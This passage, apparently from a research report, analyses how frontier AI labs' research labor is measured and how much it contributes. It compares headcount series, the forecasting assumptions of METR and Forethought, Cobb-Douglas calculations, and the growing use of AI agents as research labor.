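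A fall in the share of employees doing research would change σ only modestly. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, a σ of 2.58 would imply a roughly 380-fold rise in compute per employee. If the research share also halved, compute per researcher would rise about 760-fold, and the true σ would be 2.88. The difference of 0.3 is smaller than the baseline estimate's standard error, which is 0.34 or 0.66 depending on how Whitfill and Wu calculate it.

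The same mistake is serious when estimating the growth of research labor. OpenAI's headcount grew about 2.4x a year between February 2023 and the end of 2024. If the share of its staff doing research halved over that period, its research staff grew only about 1.7x a year. The panel's headcounts are therefore much more useful for estimating σ than for determining whether the growth of research labor sped up.

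PitchBook's errors probably have little effect on the result. Commercial trackers seem to have reported about twice OpenAI's actual headcount after 2023, but this affects only the panel's last year, 2024, and excluding that year barely changed either estimate.

### What other models assume about labor

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a far simpler labor series in its February 2026 research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The note assumes human research labor doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. It describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses," drawn from other forecasting models and asking around.

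The guess of 2x a year before 2029 looks reasonable. Anthropic's research staff has probably grown between 1.5x and 2.4x a year since the end of 2024, and OpenAI's between 1.3x and 2.0x a year since early 2023, so the guess is in the middle of Anthropic's range but at the top of OpenAI's. The sudden drop in 2029 has no such support, though growth must slow at some point, if only because the labs will run out of experienced people to hire.

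METR's note simplifies the AI Futures Model, a detailed forecast from the AI Futures Project, from 33 parameters to 8. The AI Futures Model treats coding separately from "research taste," the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Doubling a lab's staff may double its coding capacity without improving its research taste much. The AI Futures Model also treats labor and compute as slight complements, with a central σ of about 0.87. That is close to Whitfill and Wu's 0.89 but far from both of their main estimates. Because METR took its inputs partly from other forecasting models, similar labor assumptions in the two models wouldn't be independent evidence.

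#### Researchers in a whole field

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies on counts of a much larger group. Forethought, a research organization, sought to estimate r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality or efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems did all the research, progress would keep accelerating with r above 1 and gradually slow with r below 1.

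Forethought based its estimates of r on work in which Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Forethought cautions that the average quality of researchers may have changed, and that a different count might have been more suitable.

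The choice of count could decide whether r is above 1. Image-recognition software doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or 1.33 doublings a year. Dividing that by the yearly doublings of research effort gives a crude value for r:

| Growth in research effort | Doublings of effort a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| 2.2x a year | 1.14 | 1.2 |
| 3.0x a year | 1.58 | 0.8 |

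The first rate is the growth in the number of ICLR authors, and the second is the growth in OpenAI's headcount since early 2023. Neither matches the field or period of the image-recognition data, so the table shows only how sensitive the answer is to the growth rate. If frontier labs make most of the important improvements and their research staff grows faster than the field, counting everyone in the field makes r too high. Forethought notes that most of the world's AI researchers, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, don't work on the most capable models.

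#### Which series rest on data

| Source | Growth in research labor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu | Varies by lab and year | Tracker estimates of all staff at four labs |
| Tadepalli | 2.4x a year | Growth in all staff at AI labs |
| Forethought | Varies by field | Epoch AI's counts of researchers in each field |
| METR | 2x a year until 2029, then 1.1x | Educated guess |

No series in the table counts research staff at frontier labs. The series based on data include either salespeople or researchers who never work on a frontier model. METR's series is meant to describe those staff, but it isn't based on a count.

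### How much faster hiring adds to research

METR's formula makes it possible to calculate how much a change in the growth of research labor would matter. It combines labor and compute like this:

research input = labor^α × compute^ζ

This is the Cobb-Douglas form, the special case in which σ equals 1. METR assumes that α and ζ sum to between 0.8 and 1, and that α is 12% to 35% of that sum. Values near the middle of these ranges are α = 0.225 and ζ = 0.675. METR also assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the same figure for growth in the world's AI computing capacity in the most recent year, though research compute at any one lab may grow at a different rate.

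| Growth in labor | Contribution of labor | Contribution of compute | Growth in research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.4^0.225 = 1.08 | 2.6^0.675 = 1.91 | 2.06x |
| 2.0x | 2.0^0.225 = 1.17 | 2.6^0.675 = 1.91 | 2.23x |
| 2.2x | 2.2^0.225 = 1.19 | 2.6^0.675 = 1.91 | 2.28x |

Raising labor growth from 1.4x to 2x a year raises the growth of research input from about 2.06x to 2.23x. After a year, the lab with faster hiring has 43% more researchers than the slower one but only 8% more research input. Compute accounts for about 90% of the logarithmic growth in research input when labor grows 1.4x a year, and about 80% when it grows 2x.

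Small yearly differences compound, however, and after three years the faster-hiring lab would have 27% more research input. The effect on AI progress depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which METR represents with a separate exponent, β, between 0.3 and 1. If β is 0.5 and the amount of automation stays the same, the yearly growth factor of software efficiency eventually settles at the square of that of research input, which would be 4.2x with slow hiring and 5.0x with fast hiring. So even with a small α, a hiring boom could noticeably speed up progress, though the full effect would take some years to appear.

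#### When labor would matter more

Labor would matter more if its exponent were larger. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites an argument by Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, that the exponents could be roughly 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. With those values, raising labor growth from 1.4x to 2x increases the growth of research input from 1.85x to 2.25x, a gain of 22% a year instead of 8%. But Greenblatt's exponent applies to making each researcher faster. The gain from adding headcount alone is probably smaller, because additional people have to coordinate and may duplicate each other's work.

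Slower compute growth would also make labor more important. METR expects compute growth to fall eventually to 1.25x a year. If labor still doubled every year at that point, it would account for about half of the growth in research input. For now, spending on compute is growing much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists annual growth of 4x at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. In the Cobb-Douglas form, faster compute growth doesn't reduce the 8% gain from faster hiring, but it makes that gain a smaller share of the total.

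If labor and compute are complements, faster hiring becomes much more valuable over time, because compute is growing faster than labor and researchers become the scarce input. If σ is 0.5 and everything else in the example starts out the same, faster hiring adds 12% to research input in the first year. After five years, the lab whose staff doubled every year would have 3.3 times as much research input as the lab whose staff grew 1.4x a year, compared with only 1.5 times as much in the Cobb-Douglas case. Because Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, they don't settle how much the hiring boom contributed to faster AI progress. Labor could have been a minor input or close to becoming the bottleneck.

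### AI agents as research labor

All these calculations treat research labor as something people do. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labor in the years they studied, which they consider very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. For the period after AI can replace human researchers, their model has a different equation:

research labor = human researchers + copies of AI researchers

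The number of copies of an AI agent a lab can run depends on how much compute it sets aside for them and how much each copy needs. Current agents can't fully replace a researcher, but they do enough of the work that headcount measures research labor less accurately than it did in 2022.

The clearest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Before June 2026, AI agents in the company's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Headcounts do not include this agent time, which in a research group of 500 people would equal the working hours of 1,550 additional full-time staff.

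Running time doesn't directly measure useful work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did. Results in the November follow-up were also mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

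How much the agents add to research labor depends on how much human work an agent-workday is equivalent to. The next table uses OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays and METR's formula with α = 0.225, under the simplifying assumption that agent work and human work can be added together.

| Value of an agent-workday | Labor per human researcher | Gain in research input |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a human workday | 4.1 | 37% |
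| Half a human workday | 2.55 | 23% |
| A tenth of a human workday | 1.31 | 6% |

Even in the last row, the gain is almost as large as the 8% from a year of hiring at 2x instead of 1.4x. Agents also use computing power that could otherwise run experiments, so the net gain would be somewhat smaller.

#### Growth in the use of agents

Agent use has also grown far faster than any lab can hire. Epoch AI's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Edelman and Emberson, October 2026) values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. It estimates the recent growth rate by fitting trend lines with a change of slope. OpenAI's headcount, by comparison, has been doubling every ten or eleven months. Doubling monthly for a year would multiply agent use by about 4,000, so the trend can't last long.

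The dollar value is an imperfect measure of work. It could rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model or leave agents running on tasks of little value. It could also understate growth, because the same money buys more over time; Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter. Use is also uneven. In mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used a little over $600 of agent time a day, while a member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median for people who design experiments may be higher.

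#### From code to research labor

Anthropic has published a different kind of evidence. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa used this to estimate how much more each researcher produces. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI tools, and output depends equally on coding and everything else, then

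increase in output per researcher = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8x

The result hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other research work. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x with an allowance for AI helping more with unimportant code than with critical code.

An increase of this size would matter as much as hiring. If it built up between the end of 2024 and spring 2026, output per researcher grew about 1.9x a year. Anthropic's research staff grew perhaps 2.0x a year over roughly the same period. Its research labor would then have grown nearly 4x a year, and headcount would capture only about half of that growth on a log scale.

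The estimate could easily be too high. According to The Decoder, Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." AI models may use more lines of code to do the same thing, and developers with AI tools wrote more lines per task in an early-2025 trial by METR. Correcting for that trial's central estimate reduces the increase to about 2x. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, such as a web page that shows a project's progress. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

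In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of two. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kwa, because Anthropic was describing overall progress, which also depends on compute. If each researcher produced 2.8 times as much, progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.8 with Greenblatt's exponents, or about 1.3 with the smaller exponent in the METR example.

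### Proposed measures of automation

Headcount no longer captures much of the growth in research labor, so the labs and outside groups have proposed measuring AI's contribution directly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the lab allocates its compute. Anthropic puts the first measure at 26%, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

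METR's model can convert a share like this into an estimate of research labor. It assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI does a fraction f of the tasks, this is equivalent to multiplying the human staff by 1 / (1 − f). A share of 26% gives 1.35x, while Kwa's 2.5x would require AI to do 60% of the tasks. Part of the gap is probably because the 26% counts only work that AI leads, and AI also helps with a lot of other work. But an outsider adjusting Anthropic's research headcount for automation could defend either multiplier, and they differ by almost a factor of two.

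Epoch AI has proposed a classification of research work that would make such shares easier to compare between labs. It divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. OpenAI applied it to the text its coding agents produced and found that use of the agents grew in every category between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. But the amount of text is a poor measure of importance, because a decision to cancel a failing project may take one sentence.

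Epoch AI has also tried to measure output from outside the labs, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each contribution by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates also cover software engineers working on a product, who may gain more from coding agents than researchers do.

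Surveys of staff are cheaper but less reliable. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing research on how difficult it is to get accurate answers to such questions, and recommended a larger sample and more detailed response options. In an earlier METR trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about the same amount.
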